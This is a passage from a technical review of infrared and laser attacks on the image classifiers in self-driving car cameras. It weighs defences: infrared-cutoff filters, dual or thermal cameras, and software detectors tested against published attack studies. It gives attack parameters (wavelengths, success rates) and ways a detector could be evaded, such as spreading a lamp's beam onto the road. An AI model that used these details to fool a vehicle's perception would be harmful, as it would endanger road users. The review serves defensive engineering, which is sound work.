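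Light behind a lens also arrives as a cone rather than as parallel rays. For a cone with a full angle of up to 20 degrees, Andover's *Optical Bandpass Filters Fundamentals* recommends halving the shift that the formula gives for the outermost rays. At the centre of the image, where those rays arrive at 10 degrees, the resulting shift is little more than 1 nanometre, so the problem is limited to the outer parts of the image. Its size there depends on the lens, because light can reach the filter at a much smaller angle than it enters the camera.

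At the edge of the image, the cutoff shifts to shorter wavelengths, so the camera loses some red light there, but the shift lets in no extra infrared. For example, an older traffic light with a filament bulb has a red lens that passes everything beyond 610 nanometres. The camera receives its light from 610 to about 680 nanometres at the centre of the image but only up to 658 at the edge, which is roughly 30% less red. Red LEDs in traffic lights commonly emit at around 630 nanometres, so they lose less, but their emission is close to the wavelength where transmission starts to fall.

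This matters because a traffic light often moves towards the edge of the image as the car approaches the stop line. Software tuned to a certain brightness or shade of red could miss the light there or classify it as amber, and running a red light is much worse than stopping for a phantom one. Biertümpfel and Reichel calculated that shifting the cutoff by 4 nanometres causes a colour error of 0.002 on a standard scale, twice the smallest error people can notice. At 30 degrees, the cutoff shifts more than five times as far.

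The upper end of the blocked range also moves to shorter wavelengths when light arrives at an angle, which can let infrared in. At 30 degrees, the FLIR filter's upper limit would move from 1,100 to about 1,065 nanometres, where silicon hardly responds. But if a coating blocks only up to 950 nanometres, its limit falls to 920 at the same angle, and light from a 940-nanometre lamp can pass through. Biertümpfel and Reichel show a coating designed for angles of up to 20 degrees that passes much more infrared from 900 nanometres upward at larger angles. A tester should therefore repeat the bench test with the infrared lamp near the corner of the image.

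Absorbing glass largely avoids both problems. Light arriving at 30 degrees travels about 6% farther through the glass, so absorption rises a little, but the absorption curve does not shift in wavelength. This is the main reason to pay for absorbing glass in wide-angle cameras. A maker that uses only a coating can choose a longer cutoff wavelength to keep enough red at the edge of the image, but the centre then receives more deep red light.

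### The direct test of a filter

Kühr and colleagues tested a Sony IMX708 image sensor with and without a cutoff filter. The image processing was the same in both cases, so any difference had to come from the filter. They placed their spinning infrared display in front of a sign and gave the images to two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small. Without the filter, the attack success rate was 100% for both. With the filter, the display disappeared from the image, and both classifiers identified the sign correctly in every image, with an average confidence of about 93%.

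The 93% confidence figure helps to rule out a weaker effect, in which the infrared disturbs the software without changing its answer. In the team's other tests, with the display's lights off, average confidence was about 98% to 100% for ResNet-50 and 67% to 76% for ConvNeXt small, so the mean of the two models was below 90%. The conditions were not identical, but 93% gives no sign that infrared was still disturbing the software.

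The result is convincing for this attack, but the test covered few conditions. The team tried two patterns (a full circle and two sectors of a circle), two models and one type of LED, at 860 nanometres. They do not state the distance or the strength of the filter. Nearly any filter blocks 860 nanometres well, because it is far above a typical cutoff. The 780-nanometre laser used by Sato and colleagues is closer to the cutoff and would be a harder test. The display's LEDs were also weak compared with a 30-watt lamp. Nobody has published the same comparison for a laser, a strong lamp, light at the edge of the image or a moving car.

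Sato and colleagues removed the filter from one of their test cameras. They recommend that makers of self-driving cars use filters or another adequate defence.

### What a filter does not stop

A cutoff filter has to pass visible light, so it cannot stop attacks that use visible light. Kühr and colleagues demonstrated this with a second version of their display, which had coloured LEDs. They tested six colours in front of a stop sign at 5 to 20 metres and three brightness levels. Blue, cyan and magenta circles made the software misread the sign in every frame. A red circle never worked at 5 metres, but worked in 42% to 99% of frames at 10 metres and in all frames at 20 metres. Green and yellow were less effective overall.

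People can see these colours, so the attacker loses the main advantage of infrared. But a driverless car depends on its software, so visible attacks remain a serious threat to it even if every camera has a perfect filter.

The FLIR filter also passes over 85% of the light from a red laser at 650 nanometres. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, reports that lasers at this wavelength can hide objects from a camera in both bright and dark surroundings. In a related experiment, infrared LEDs had no effect on the camera, as would be expected if it had a filter, but laser beams pointed straight at it blinded it for about three seconds.

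A band of deep red light lies between clearly visible red and the blocked range. At 700 nanometres, the human eye has less than 1% of its peak sensitivity, so a source looks much dimmer to a person than to a camera. The FLIR specification does not guarantee any particular transmission in this band. An attacker could try to use this gap, but the source becomes easier to see as its wavelength approaches visible red. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing* (2026), a paper on near-infrared images from vehicle cameras, reports that even 850-nanometre lamps give off a faint red glow, while 940-nanometre lamps are hidden. A filter therefore pushes attackers from invisible wavelengths towards ones that people may notice. A shorter cutoff would narrow the gap but also block more light from red signals.

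Very strong direct sources can also overcome a filter. With a density of 2, a pixel still reaches its maximum if the source would have produced at least 100 times that maximum without the filter. A powerful lamp or laser close to the lens can exceed this at night, when exposures are long. Blinding the camera is easier than imitating an object, since the light needs no particular shape or colour. A filter means an attacker needs a stronger source to blind the camera, but the car still needs a safe response when the camera is blinded.

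### Why infrared-absorbing film on signs does not work

Where cameras are hard to change, signs could instead be covered with a film that absorbs infrared, so that they don't reflect the attacker's light. Zimmer and colleagues tried several such films on a 20 km/h speed limit sign and found that the films considerably hampered recognition in ordinary light. They published example photographs but no recognition rates. The films probably hampered recognition because they also absorbed some visible light or changed the sign's colours.

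A perfectly clear film could stop attacks projected onto a sign, but not a lamp pointed at the camera or an infrared display in front of the sign, because that light never touches the film. Road authorities would also have to treat every sign that matters, replace worn film and make sure the film did not spoil the reflective surface drivers rely on at night. A filter in the camera protects the car at every sign, including those on private land and at roadworks.

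### The difficulty of retrofitting cars

Adding a filter is fairly simple while engineers are still designing a camera, but much harder once the car is on the road. Kühr and colleagues note that such changes can even be infeasible at that stage. FLIR warns that removing the filter from one of its cameras alters the optical path and may make the camera hard to focus. Inserting a filter also alters the optical path and may cause the same problem.

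A flat plate behind the lens moves the point of focus back by t(1 − 1/n), where t is its thickness and n its refractive index. This shift is about 0.1 millimetres for the 0.3-millimetre absorbing glass, which has an index of 1.54, and about 0.34 millimetres for a 1-millimetre plate like FLIR's. A camera with 3-micrometre pixels and an aperture of f/2 stays sharp only if its sensor is within about 0.006 millimetres of the point of focus. Even the thin plate would therefore blur the image badly unless a technician moved the lens or the sensor, but vehicle cameras are usually sealed, with a fixed focus.

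A filter in front of the lens would avoid this, since a flat plate there does not change the focus for distant objects. But it would receive light from the camera's full angle of view, which Wang and colleagues put at about 120 degrees for a forward camera, so light from the edge would arrive at 60 degrees. The formula is unreliable at such an angle, but it gives a cutoff of about 613 nanometres, which would remove most of the red from a traffic light. The plate would therefore have to be absorbing glass, and it would need to fit between the lens and the windscreen without causing reflections.

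A filter also changes the colours and the brightness at night, so the maker would have to recalibrate each type of camera and check that networks trained on unfiltered images still work. Wang and colleagues count at least six cameras on a self-driving car, so the work and the cost of parts would add up across a fleet.

For cars already sold, the realistic option is to replace the whole camera with a factory-focused version that includes a filter. A maker could start with the forward cameras that read signs and traffic lights, or fit the new version whenever a workshop replaces a damaged camera. The new camera should get the same bench test as the old one, behind the same type of windscreen, because a filter that works well on its own may perform differently at the angles at which light reaches it in the finished car.

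## Keeping night vision while blocking infrared

The main objection to cutoff filters is that they weaken a camera's night vision. Zimmer and colleagues give this as their first reason for calling filters infeasible, and Wang and colleagues also warn of it, but neither team measured the loss. It depends on how much near-infrared there is in the light at night, which varies greatly between light sources.

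Zimmer and colleagues also argue that a camera needs infrared to detect lane markings, citing Li and colleagues. But the tests that Li and colleagues describe compared near-infrared cameras with thermal cameras, which could not detect lane markings. The tests are not evidence that a colour camera with an infrared-blocking filter would fail to detect them.

### How much of the light at night is infrared

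*Spectral Identification of Lighting Type and Character* (Elvidge, Keith and colleagues, 2010) reports the spectra of 43 lamps measured in a dark room. The halogen lamps were brightest at 970 to 980 nanometres, well into the near-infrared, while the LED lamps emitted virtually nothing beyond 800 nanometres. These were general-purpose lamps. A headlamp's reflector and cover could change the spectrum somewhat, but they can't add infrared that the LED doesn't emit.

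Street lighting falls between the two. High-pressure sodium lamps, which glow golden-orange, have their strongest emission line at 819 nanometres, where silicon is still sensitive. The metal halide lamps in the study also emitted strongly there. According to *Optimized Performance Parameters for Nighttime Multispectral Satellite Imagery*, high-pressure sodium lamps produced about half of the artificial light in the European Union in 2015, with a shift to LEDs expected.

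Moonlight is reflected sunlight, so it contains visible and infrared light. Krieg (2021), in *Influence of moon and clouds on night illumination*, measured up to 0.2 lux of visible light and up to 600 microwatts per square metre between 800 and 1,700 nanometres. Silicon sensors cannot detect the longer wavelengths in that band. 0.2 lux is about 1% of the light that headlamps may cast on a sign 9 metres ahead, so moonlight matters mainly where headlamps don't reach.

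The following table estimates how much of a camera's signal comes from infrared. In the calculation, the halogen filament is an ideal hot body that is brightest at 975 nanometres, and moonlight has the spectrum of a body at the sun's temperature. The clear pixel converts 70% of visible photons, and this share falls steadily beyond 700 nanometres, reaching 7% at 1,000. The windscreen passes 70% of visible light and 25% of infrared.

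| Light source | Infrared share without a windscreen | Infrared share behind a windscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Halogen headlamps | 63% | 38% |
| Moonlight | 35% | 16% |
| White LED headlamps | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

With an infrared-enhanced sensor behind the windscreen, the infrared share of the signal from halogen light rises to about half. The share is also higher in coloured pixels, because their filters block much of the visible light but pass the infrared.

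The objection therefore becomes much weaker as LED headlamps replace halogen ones. Some infrared will still come from the moon, older street lamps and other people's cars. But a carmaker that combines LED headlamps with a camera that has no infrared filter gains little infrared light from its own headlamps, and the camera remains just as exposed to an attacker's infrared light.

### A worked example

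What matters in the dark is the signal-to-noise ratio. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects S electrons has a noise of about √S. The electronics add a read noise r, and the two combine as

signal-to-noise ratio = S / √(S + r²)

Suppose a pixel showing a pedestrian's coat collects 100 electrons from visible light, with a read noise of 3 electrons. Under halogen headlamps and behind the windscreen from the table, infrared adds 62 electrons. A filter like FLIR's removes the infrared and up to 15% of the visible light, leaving at least 85 electrons.

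| Headlamps | Electrons without and with a filter | Signal-to-noise ratio without and with a filter | Exposure needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen | 162 and 85 | 12.4 and 8.8 | 1.9 times as long |
| Halogen, with a windscreen that passes infrared as well as visible light | 273 and 85 | 16.3 and 8.8 | 3.2 times as long |
| LED | 100 and 85 | 9.6 and 8.8 | 1.2 times as long |

Under LED headlamps, the remaining loss comes from the visible light that the filter blocks, and a better anti-reflection coating could reduce it.

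A longer exposure makes up for the lost light but adds motion blur. At 50 km/h, a car moves 14 centimetres in 10 milliseconds and 26 centimetres in 19. If the exposure can't increase, the camera loses range. The light that a headlamp casts on a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance, so a coat that gives a certain signal at 60 metres without a filter would give the same signal with one at about 43 metres under halogen headlamps, or 55 metres under LEDs. The 17-metre loss with halogen is serious, since a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about 1.2 seconds. These estimates are simplified, because a real headlamp does not light all distances evenly.

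More signal does not always make a pedestrian easier to detect, though. *Visibility Constrained Wide-band Illumination Spectrum Design for Seeing-in-the-Dark* (2023) notes that many materials reflect light almost identically beyond 850 nanometres. A coat that stands out from a hedge in visible light may match it in infrared, and the reverse also happens.

Suppose the background gives half as much visible light as the coat, and divide the difference between them by its noise. If the background also reflects half as much infrared as the coat, adding the filter lowers this ratio from 5.0 to 3.5. But if they reflect infrared equally, the filter raises the ratio from 2.9 to 3.5, because the infrared was adding noise but no contrast. A maker would have to measure the effect on real roads, with and without the filter.

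The loss also matters less for traffic lights and signs. Traffic lights produce their own light, and signs reflect headlamp light back towards the car, so a filtered camera usually gets plenty of signal from both. These are also the objects for which a car depends most on its cameras. A pedestrian in dark clothing is harder for the filtered camera to detect, but other sensors can help, which is why Wang and colleagues suggest combining the camera with lidar.

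### Does a filter make colours wrong?

Wang and colleagues also object that a filter makes a camera's colours "inaccurate or wrong". They cite two papers, and both titles concern sensors that record colour and infrared together. Colour correction is difficult in such sensors because infrared reaches the colour pixels, which a cutoff filter prevents.

Optics specialists describe the opposite effect. Biertümpfel and Reichel give correct colour as the filter's main purpose. Beyond about 670 nanometres, the blue and green pixels respond as well as the red ones, so the camera cannot identify the light as deep red or infrared. The Imaging Source's *When (and Why) to Choose a Color Camera Without an IR Cut* (2025) shows in photographs that the picture has a strong red cast without a filter. Automatic correction removes the cast but leaves the colours paler than they should be. The company sells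 cameras with and without the filter, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating the difference.

The correction is incomplete because the camera's three measurements can't determine four unknowns, which are the red, green, blue and infrared signals. Suppose a red object gives signals of 80 in red, 20 in green and 20 in blue, and infrared adds 60 to each. The camera records 140, 80 and 80, which reduces the ratio of red to green from 4 to 1.75. Subtracting 60 from every channel would restore the colour, but the camera can't work out that number from its three measurements alone.

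The arrays with clear pixels have a further problem. One way to estimate green in an RCCB camera is to subtract the red and blue signals from the clear one. If infrared adds the same amount I to each pixel, the result is

(R + G + B + I) − (R + I) − (B + I) = G − I

Infrared makes the estimated green too low, which turns the picture magenta. An RCCC camera has only red and clear pixels. A red light and an infrared lamp each produce about the same signal in both kinds of pixel, so the colour signal alone can't distinguish the lamp from a red traffic light. An infrared-blocking filter therefore improves the colour information for reading traffic lights.

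Software trained on unfiltered images may make more mistakes once a filter blocks infrared, until engineers retrain it. Vegetation, for example, is brighter in near-infrared than in visible light, as Li and colleagues show, so grass looks darker through the filter. Colours also look stronger. Engineers can't simply convert the old training images, because nobody knows how much infrared each pixel contained. They need new recordings, ideally from a car that carries both a filtered and an unfiltered camera.

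This work comes from changing the camera, so a maker that removed a filter would also have to do it. Wang and colleagues expect engineers to correct the colours separately for different scenes and camera types. This takes more work without a filter, because the amount of infrared differs between a halogen-lit road, an LED-lit street and daylight. A filter removes most of that variation, although Active Silicon's *Tech Focus* (2024) notes that a filtered camera may still need some colour correction.

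### Switching the filter or separating the infrared

Some carmakers will still want infrared at night, for instance because their cars have halogen headlamps or infrared lamps. One option is a movable filter. According to Active Silicon, which makes cameras of this kind, the filter stays in front of the sensor in good light. When it gets dark, the camera retracts the filter and switches to black and white.

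Removing the infrared filter at night leaves the camera protected by day but exposed when the attacks work best. In the filter test by Kühr and colleagues, the infrared display fooled the classifiers only when the filter was absent. The camera also loses the colour of traffic lights in night mode.

A maker could use the mechanism better by moving the filter back whenever the software detects a sign, and accepting the sign only if the software still detects it. If the filter takes half a second to move, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres during the check, so the check would have to start early. The moving part would also have to survive years of vibration.

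New light detectors might do the same without moving parts. Zimmer and colleagues point to one made from perovskite, a semiconductor crystal, that Ma and colleagues presented in *Nature Communications* in 2024. It could produce natural colours without a removable filter and remain sensitive to infrared at night. But if the night image contains infrared, it has the same weakness as a camera with a retracted filter. *Monolithic Perovskite–Silicon Dual-Band Photodetector for Efficient Spectral Light Discrimination* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes a related device with distinct responses to visible and near-infrared light. A sensor made of such detectors could be safer if it recorded both signals at once, because software could then compare them at every pixel.

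RGB-IR sensors already make this comparison possible, though with less detail. They replace some colour filters with filters that pass only infrared. Li and colleagues describe a design with one infrared pixel in every block of 16. The software estimates the infrared at the neighbouring colour pixels and subtracts it, which solves the problem of the fourth unknown. The infrared image can still be used to find pedestrians.

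Subtraction works well for moderate amounts of infrared but poorly against an attacker's lamp. Suppose the lamp adds 400 electrons to a pixel with 100 electrons of visible light. The pixel's noise is √500, or about 22, and the infrared measurement's noise is √400, or 20. These combine to √900, or 30, so the signal-to-noise ratio after subtraction is 3.3, compared with about 9 behind a cutoff filter. If the lamp drives the colour pixel to its maximum, subtraction can't recover the visible light at all.

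The right amount to subtract also depends on the wavelength, because the colour filters pass different shares of infrared at 780 and 940 nanometres. Subtracting 10% too little would leave 40 of the lamp's 400 electrons in the picture, enough to tint a sign.

The infrared pixels may be more useful for detecting attacks. A sign with a bright infrared patch that is missing from the visible image is suspect, even if the colours cannot be corrected. The detection threshold would have to be set carefully, because halogen lamps, low sun and other cars' infrared lamps are also bright in this band.

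A better version of the sensor would block infrared at every colour pixel but not at the infrared pixels. *Stereoscopic Dark Flash for Low-light Photography* (2019) reports that Spooren and colleagues showed how to build a compact, low-cost camera like this by putting tiny interference filters on individual pixels, but that such cameras were hard to obtain. This design would protect the colour image at all times and still provide an infrared one. The filters would presumably have the same angle problem as other interference coatings, and strong infrared could leak from one pixel to the next.

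### Using the car's own infrared lamps

A car can also light the scene with its own infrared lamp and use a camera filter that passes only visible light and a narrow band around the lamp's wavelength, usually 850 or 940 nanometres. Li and colleagues report that makers now prefer 940, because people can't see it at all and sunlight at the ground contains less than half as much light at 940 as at 850.

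A narrow band at 940 nanometres would exclude the 780-nanometre laser, the 808-nanometre lamp and the 860-nanometre display from the sign experiments. It would not exclude a 940-nanometre lamp, which anyone can buy. The band also can't be very narrow in a wide-angle camera, because a filter coating's passband shifts to shorter wavelengths when light arrives at an angle. A filter with an effective index of 2 that has to pass 940 nanometres at both 0 and 30 degrees must pass everything from 940 to 971 nanometres for light that arrives straight on, according to the formula for tilted coatings. The band must be wider still to allow for the width and temperature drift of the night-vision lamp's emission.

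Timing can help distinguish the car's own infrared light from other sources when wavelength can't. If the car's lamp flashes in every second frame, any infrared light that stays equally bright when the lamp is off must come from another source. Range-gated cameras go further by sending out short pulses of light and opening the sensor for only 0.01 to 2 microseconds, after a delay that corresponds to a certain distance. Light takes one microsecond to travel to an object 150 metres away and back. Several exposures with different delays give slices of the scene at different distances. Li and colleagues report that oncoming headlamps have almost no effect on the image.

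An attacker's steady lamp should be easy to recognise in such a camera, because it would appear in the slices for every distance, while a real object appears only in the slices for its own distance. Infrared light projected onto a real sign is harder to recognise, because the sign also returns the car's pulse from the correct distance. The short exposures would weaken the attacker's light relative to the pulse, but how much depends on the power of both sources.

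### Adding a second camera

A car can use two cameras, one with an infrared filter and one without, so that the second still collects all the light. The filtered camera reads signs and traffic lights, and the unfiltered one helps find pedestrians and animals. Anything bright that appears only in the unfiltered image is probably infrared. Cars with several forward cameras could do this by adding a filter to one of them, if their fields of view overlap.

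*Stereoscopic Dark Flash for Low-light Photography* describes a prototype of such a pair, built for taking photographs in dim rooms. The paper's dataset contains only indoor scenes, to limit stray infrared and ultraviolet light, so its results do not apply directly to roads.

The two cameras also view the scene from slightly different positions. If they are 10 centimetres apart and have 6-millimetre lenses and 3-micrometre pixels, a sign 20 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. Software has to align the images before comparing them.

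*A Dual Sensor Computational Camera for High Quality Dark Videography* (2022) describes a camera that avoids the shift by putting two sensors behind one lens. A glass cube reflects light up to about 700 nanometres to a colour sensor and transmits the near-infrared to a monochrome one. Each sensor gets nearly all the light in its own band, so capturing one image doesn't degrade the other. The design makes the camera bulkier, and the sensors need precise alignment.

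In either arrangement, the car needs a rule for when the filtered and infrared images disagree. The filtered image should take priority for signs and traffic lights, since their meaning depends on visible light. But a pedestrian who appears only in infrared may be real, because a person in dark clothing can be too dim for the filtered camera to detect. Braking gently while another sensor checks is safer than dismissing the detection.

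A thermal camera provides a more independent check, because a near-infrared pattern that resembles a pedestrian in a colour camera's image would lack the heat of a body. An attacker's lamp might still show up as a small warm object. In experiments that Li and colleagues cite, thermal systems detected pedestrians at 165 metres at night, compared with 59 metres for near-infrared cameras with their own lamps. Fog also affects thermal cameras much less than near-infrared ones.

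A filtered colour camera therefore works well with a thermal camera, which more than makes up for the lost range in detecting pedestrians. The thermal camera can't check signs or lane markings, though, because it doesn't detect them. Attackers can also target it separately. Zimmer and colleagues cite research on fooling thermal pedestrian detectors with small light bulbs and special clothing.

### Which designs are on the road

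Thermal cameras have been used outside the cabin the longest. Li and colleagues list them in the Cadillac DeVille (2000), Honda Legend (2004), BMW 7 Series (2005) and Peugeot 508 (2018). Toyota introduced near-infrared night vision with its own lamps in 2002, but its Lexus brand dropped night vision from 2014. By 2022, thermal cameras had overtaken near-infrared ones in this market. It is less clear which 2025 and 2026 models offer thermal cameras.

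OmniVision sells RGB-IR sensors for vehicles, but that does not show which cars use them or whether they face the road. Near-infrared cameras are better established inside the car. Li and colleagues found in 2022 that they dominated the driver-monitoring market. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing* notes that European rules have required new cars to warn drowsy and distracted drivers since July 2024, which encourages the use of such cameras. Because these cameras face the driver, they do not protect the car's ability to read road signs.

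Switchable filters are established in surveillance cameras, but it is unclear whether any production car uses one in a forward camera. It is also unclear whether any production car uses filters matched to its own lamps or deliberately mixed pairs of cameras. The perovskite detectors are still laboratory devices.

None of the four infrared attack studies tested any of these designs, so the case for their protection rests on optics and calculation. The fixed cutoff filter is still the only optical defence that has been tested directly, and it reduces night vision only slightly in a car with LED headlamps. The loss is larger with halogen headlamps. For cars that have them, the most promising arrangement is a filtered camera for signs and traffic lights with a thermal or unfiltered camera beside it, because reading a sign then never depends on infrared light.

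## Detecting infrared interference in software

A carmaker could add detection software to filterless cameras already on the road without new parts or any loss of night vision. But software does less than a filter, because it can flag an image as unreliable but usually can't recover what the sign really shows.

A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless images it flags. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and setting it to catch more attacks also causes more false alarms.

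### Why general defences fall short

Researchers have developed many defences against altered images, mostly to counter stickers. A camera without an infrared-blocking filter records an infrared pattern as clearly as it records a sticker, so these defences could in principle work against infrared patterns too.

PatchCleanser is one of the strongest defenses because it has a mathematical guarantee. It runs the classifier repeatedly, each time with a mask over a different part of the image. At one position, the mask should hide the whole adversarial patch, such as a sticker, leaving only clean pixels. If the classifier's answers differ, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to decide which to use. If the classifier gives the same answer for every pair of masks, PatchCleanser certifies that answer as safe from any patch that fits under the mask.

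The guarantee assumes that the classifier can still recognise a partly covered image. This is usually true of a photograph of a dog but often not of a traffic sign. If a mask covers the left side of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, the number may look like 85. Sato and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on sign classifiers, using simulated laser spots about 10 pixels wide and masks of two sizes:

| | No defence | 9-pixel mask | 12-pixel mask |
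|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless images classified correctly | 95% | 82% | 66% |
| Attacked images classified correctly | 29% | 4% | 4% |
| Harmless images with a wrong answer certified | – | 13% | 29% |
| Attacked images with a wrong answer certified | – | 54% | 71% |

The 9-pixel mask failed against the attack, as expected for a mask too small to cover the spot. The 12-pixel mask was large enough but did no better. One classifier identified every attacked stop sign correctly without PatchCleanser and misidentified all of them with it. In an example with the larger mask, the classifier labeled all 36 masked versions of a stop sign as a yield sign, and PatchCleanser certified the wrong label because the results agreed.

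PatchCleanser also has to be given the size of the altered area in advance, and an attacker can enlarge a laser spot beyond that size. Zimmer and colleagues projected lamp patterns over the entire sign, so no mask could hide the pattern and leave enough of the sign to read.

Smoothing is a simpler defence. The local version replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and the non-local version draws on a larger region. Adversarial training instead adds attacked images to the classifier's training data. Zimmer and colleagues tested all three on digitally altered images of German signs, simulating the dark surroundings in which their attack is strongest:

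| Defence | Harmless images classified correctly | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Non-local smoothing | 95.4% | 67.7% |
| Local smoothing | 96.6% | 61.8% |
| Adversarial training | 98.7% | 62.9% |

A median filter corrects isolated wrong pixels well because most of their neighbours are right. The infrared pattern consists of larger blocks, which could cover up to three quarters of the image in these tests. Where the pattern has altered most of a pixel's neighbours, the median is wrong too. Adversarial training is still worth considering, since it cut the attack's success rate by a third with almost no loss of accuracy on harmless images. But it is far from a full solution, because the attack still worked more than six times in ten.

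Software can also check whether its results stay consistent over time. As the car approaches a real stop sign, the sign should grow steadily in the image and keep the same label. If its label or outline jumps between frames, something may be wrong. Zimmer and colleagues argue that this check would rarely expose their attack. In one drive, the classifier gave the same wrong answer in all but one of 163 frames, and motion blur alone could explain the exception.

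But that drive was their best result. In other driving tests, the attack failed in 15% to 20% of the frames, which might be enough for a consistency check to detect it. The researchers did not run such a check, partly because the code for some of them was not available. The check looks more promising against the spinning display, which often fooled classifiers at 15 metres but not at 5. The sign's label would then change as the car approached, though perhaps too late to help.

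Some consistency checks also examine an object's texture and behaviour, and how it interacts with other objects. These work for cars and pedestrians, but signs have similar textures, stand still and don't interact with anything.

### A missing reflection on the road

Because general defences do so little, all four infrared studies proposed detectors of their own. Wang and colleagues designed theirs for lamps pointed at the camera, such as the false red traffic light. They assumed that a real red light leaves a reflection on the road, while surfaces absorb infrared so strongly that an infrared lamp leaves none. The software works in four steps:

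1. A small neural network finds the light sources in the image. A colour filter then discards those that are not close to red, since infrared looks reddish or magenta to the camera.
2. An object detector and a brightness filter rule out surfaces that may reflect infrared, such as car bodies, mirrors and road signs.
3. The software picks a remaining surface, preferably the road, and looks there for a reflection that matches the light's colour and intensity.
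4. If it finds one, it accepts the light as real. If not, it can warn the driver.

The team trained the networks on two public driving datasets and on its own recordings from a city centre and an indoor car park.

The team reports its results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The light-source finder and the filter for reflective materials each reached 0.99, but the complete detector reached only 0.82. Those two parts recognise lights and materials, which is much easier than deciding whether a reflection comes from a particular light. They attribute the drop to their thresholds for choosing a surface and to interference from other lights at night.

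If the scores for attacks and harmless lights follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.82 catches about half of the attacks when it wrongly flags 10% of harmless lights, and little more than a third when it wrongly flags 5%. Wang and colleagues consider this AUC good enough to make a driver aware of a possible attack. But a driver who gets a warning at one in every ten or twenty real red lights will probably stop paying attention to the warnings.

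The assumption behind the detector is also poorly supported. The evidence for it is a demonstration in which a camera recorded visible magenta light reflected from a white wall and a green wall, but no reflection from an 850-nanometre lamp. The team does not report how bright each lamp looked to the camera or how much light the walls reflected. Without these figures, it is unclear whether the walls absorbed the infrared light, the infrared lamp was weaker or the sensor was less sensitive at that wavelength.

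Streets with a light-coloured reflective coating, however, reflected a larger share of near-infrared than of visible light throughout a seven-month study. *Evidence-based guidance on reflective pavement for urban heat mitigation in Arizona* (Schneider, Cordova Ortiz and colleagues, 2023) reports that these streets reflected 34% of near-infrared and 26% of visible light at first, and 25% and 18% at the end. It also reports that an ordinary asphalt seal coat reflects about 5% of sunlight when new and 12% to 13% once it has aged, but those figures combine visible and infrared light.

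Ordinary asphalt is much darker, in visible light as well as infrared. In *Sustainable Green Pavement Using Bio-Based Polyurethane Binder in Tunnel*, fresh asphalt reflected less than the other surfaces at every wavelength from 400 to 2,000 nanometres. Asphalt still reflects enough infrared to measure. *GeSi Nanocrystals Photo-Sensors for Optical Detection of Slippery Road Conditions* describes an ice sensor that shines lasers of 980 and 1,064 nanometres at the road and analyses the reflections from dry, wet and icy asphalt. Attacks on signs also depend on reflected infrared, as does any night-vision camera with its own infrared lamp.

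The detector more likely works because of the shape of the beam. A traffic light spreads its light over a wide area, including the road, while an attacker who wants to reach a distant camera concentrates the beam on it. Wang and colleagues put a lens in front of their lamps to do this. If the detector relies on beam shape, an attacker could evade it by letting some of the infrared fall on the road. Rain could have the same effect, because a wet road acts like a mirror at shallow angles and reflects infrared about as well as red light. On dry, dark asphalt, a real traffic light far away may leave no visible reflection and cause a false alarm.

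Sato and colleagues point out that the method also can't detect attacks projected onto signs. Signs don't normally give off light, so a missing reflection on the road isn't evidence of tampering.

### Colour, speckle and shape on the sign

For projected attacks, the evidence is on the sign itself. Sato and colleagues look for two signs of an infrared laser, a false colour and a grainy texture called speckle. The waves in a laser beam are in step with one another. When they scatter off a rough surface such as a sign, they reinforce each other in some places and cancel out in others, which produces a random pattern of bright and dark spots. The detector works as follows:

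1. A sign-recognition model finds the sign, and the software cuts it out of the image.
2. The software keeps only the pixels whose colour falls within a range measured beforehand for infrared in that camera. It needs one range for bright surroundings and another for dim ones.
3. It blurs the image to separate gradual changes in brightness from abrupt ones, and keeps the areas with abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.
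4. It raises an alarm if more than 1% of the selected area has this fine texture.

The team tested the detector on images from its outdoor experiments, which included stop signs and speed limit signs:

| | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 72 of 75 (96%) | 2 of 75 (2.7%) |
| Night | 69 of 75 (92%) | 5 of 75 (6.7%) |

These are good results for a first test, but it used too few images to say much about false alarms. With 2 false alarms in 75 images, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 9%, and with 5 in 75, from 2% to 15%. The team also measured the colour ranges in the same outdoor experiments that supplied the test images, so a new camera or an unfamiliar street would be a harder test.

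The speckle could also be too fine to detect easily. At 780 nanometres and an aperture of f/2, speckles are about 2 micrometres wide on the sensor. A 3-micrometre pixel would average over several of them, which weakens the texture. The pattern also blurs if the car moves during the exposure. The detector worked on images from slow drives, but faster driving could reduce its true positive rate. A very strong laser might also hide its own speckle, because pixels at their maximum value show neither texture nor colour.

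A lamp produces hardly any speckle, so Zimmer and colleagues chose a cue that does not depend on the light source. Their projected patterns add many edges and small patches to a sign, which normally has only a few shapes. The detector uses Segment Anything, a large neural network that divides images into regions, to count the regions on the sign. If the count exceeds a threshold, the software treats the image as an attack.

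| | Camera standing still | Camera in a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless images | 54 | 476 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 1,158 |
| Threshold | 22 shapes | 9 shapes |
| Harmless images accepted | 100% | 96.6% |
| Attacks missed | About 2% | 25.3% |

The false positive rate was zero for the still camera and 3.4% for the moving one. With the still camera, the results hardly differed between indoor and outdoor tests or between distances. In the moving car, the detector missed a quarter of the attacks, probably because the drives started 30 metres from the sign. A distant sign takes up so few pixels that the network can't separate the small patches in the pattern.

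The detector needed a much lower threshold in the moving car, apparently because the count depends on how large the sign is in the image. A working version would therefore need a threshold that changes with the sign's size. The team also chose both thresholds using the same images it then tested them on, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. The 54 harmless images from the still camera are too few to rule out a false positive rate of around 5%.

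Zimmer and colleagues conclude that their detector clearly outperforms smoothing and adversarial training, even in the moving car. This is plausible because 25% is well below the 62% to 68% that remained with the general defences. But the comparison is not quite fair, because they tested those defences on digitally altered images and the detector on photographs of real signs.

A harmless sign could also exceed a threshold of nine shapes if it has several lines of text, a sticker, peeling film or the shadow of a tree on it. The published test is not varied enough to show how often this would happen.

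Both methods also need to find the sign before they can examine it. If an attack hides the sign from the detection software, there may be no cut-out image to check.

### Excess red and blue around a bright spot

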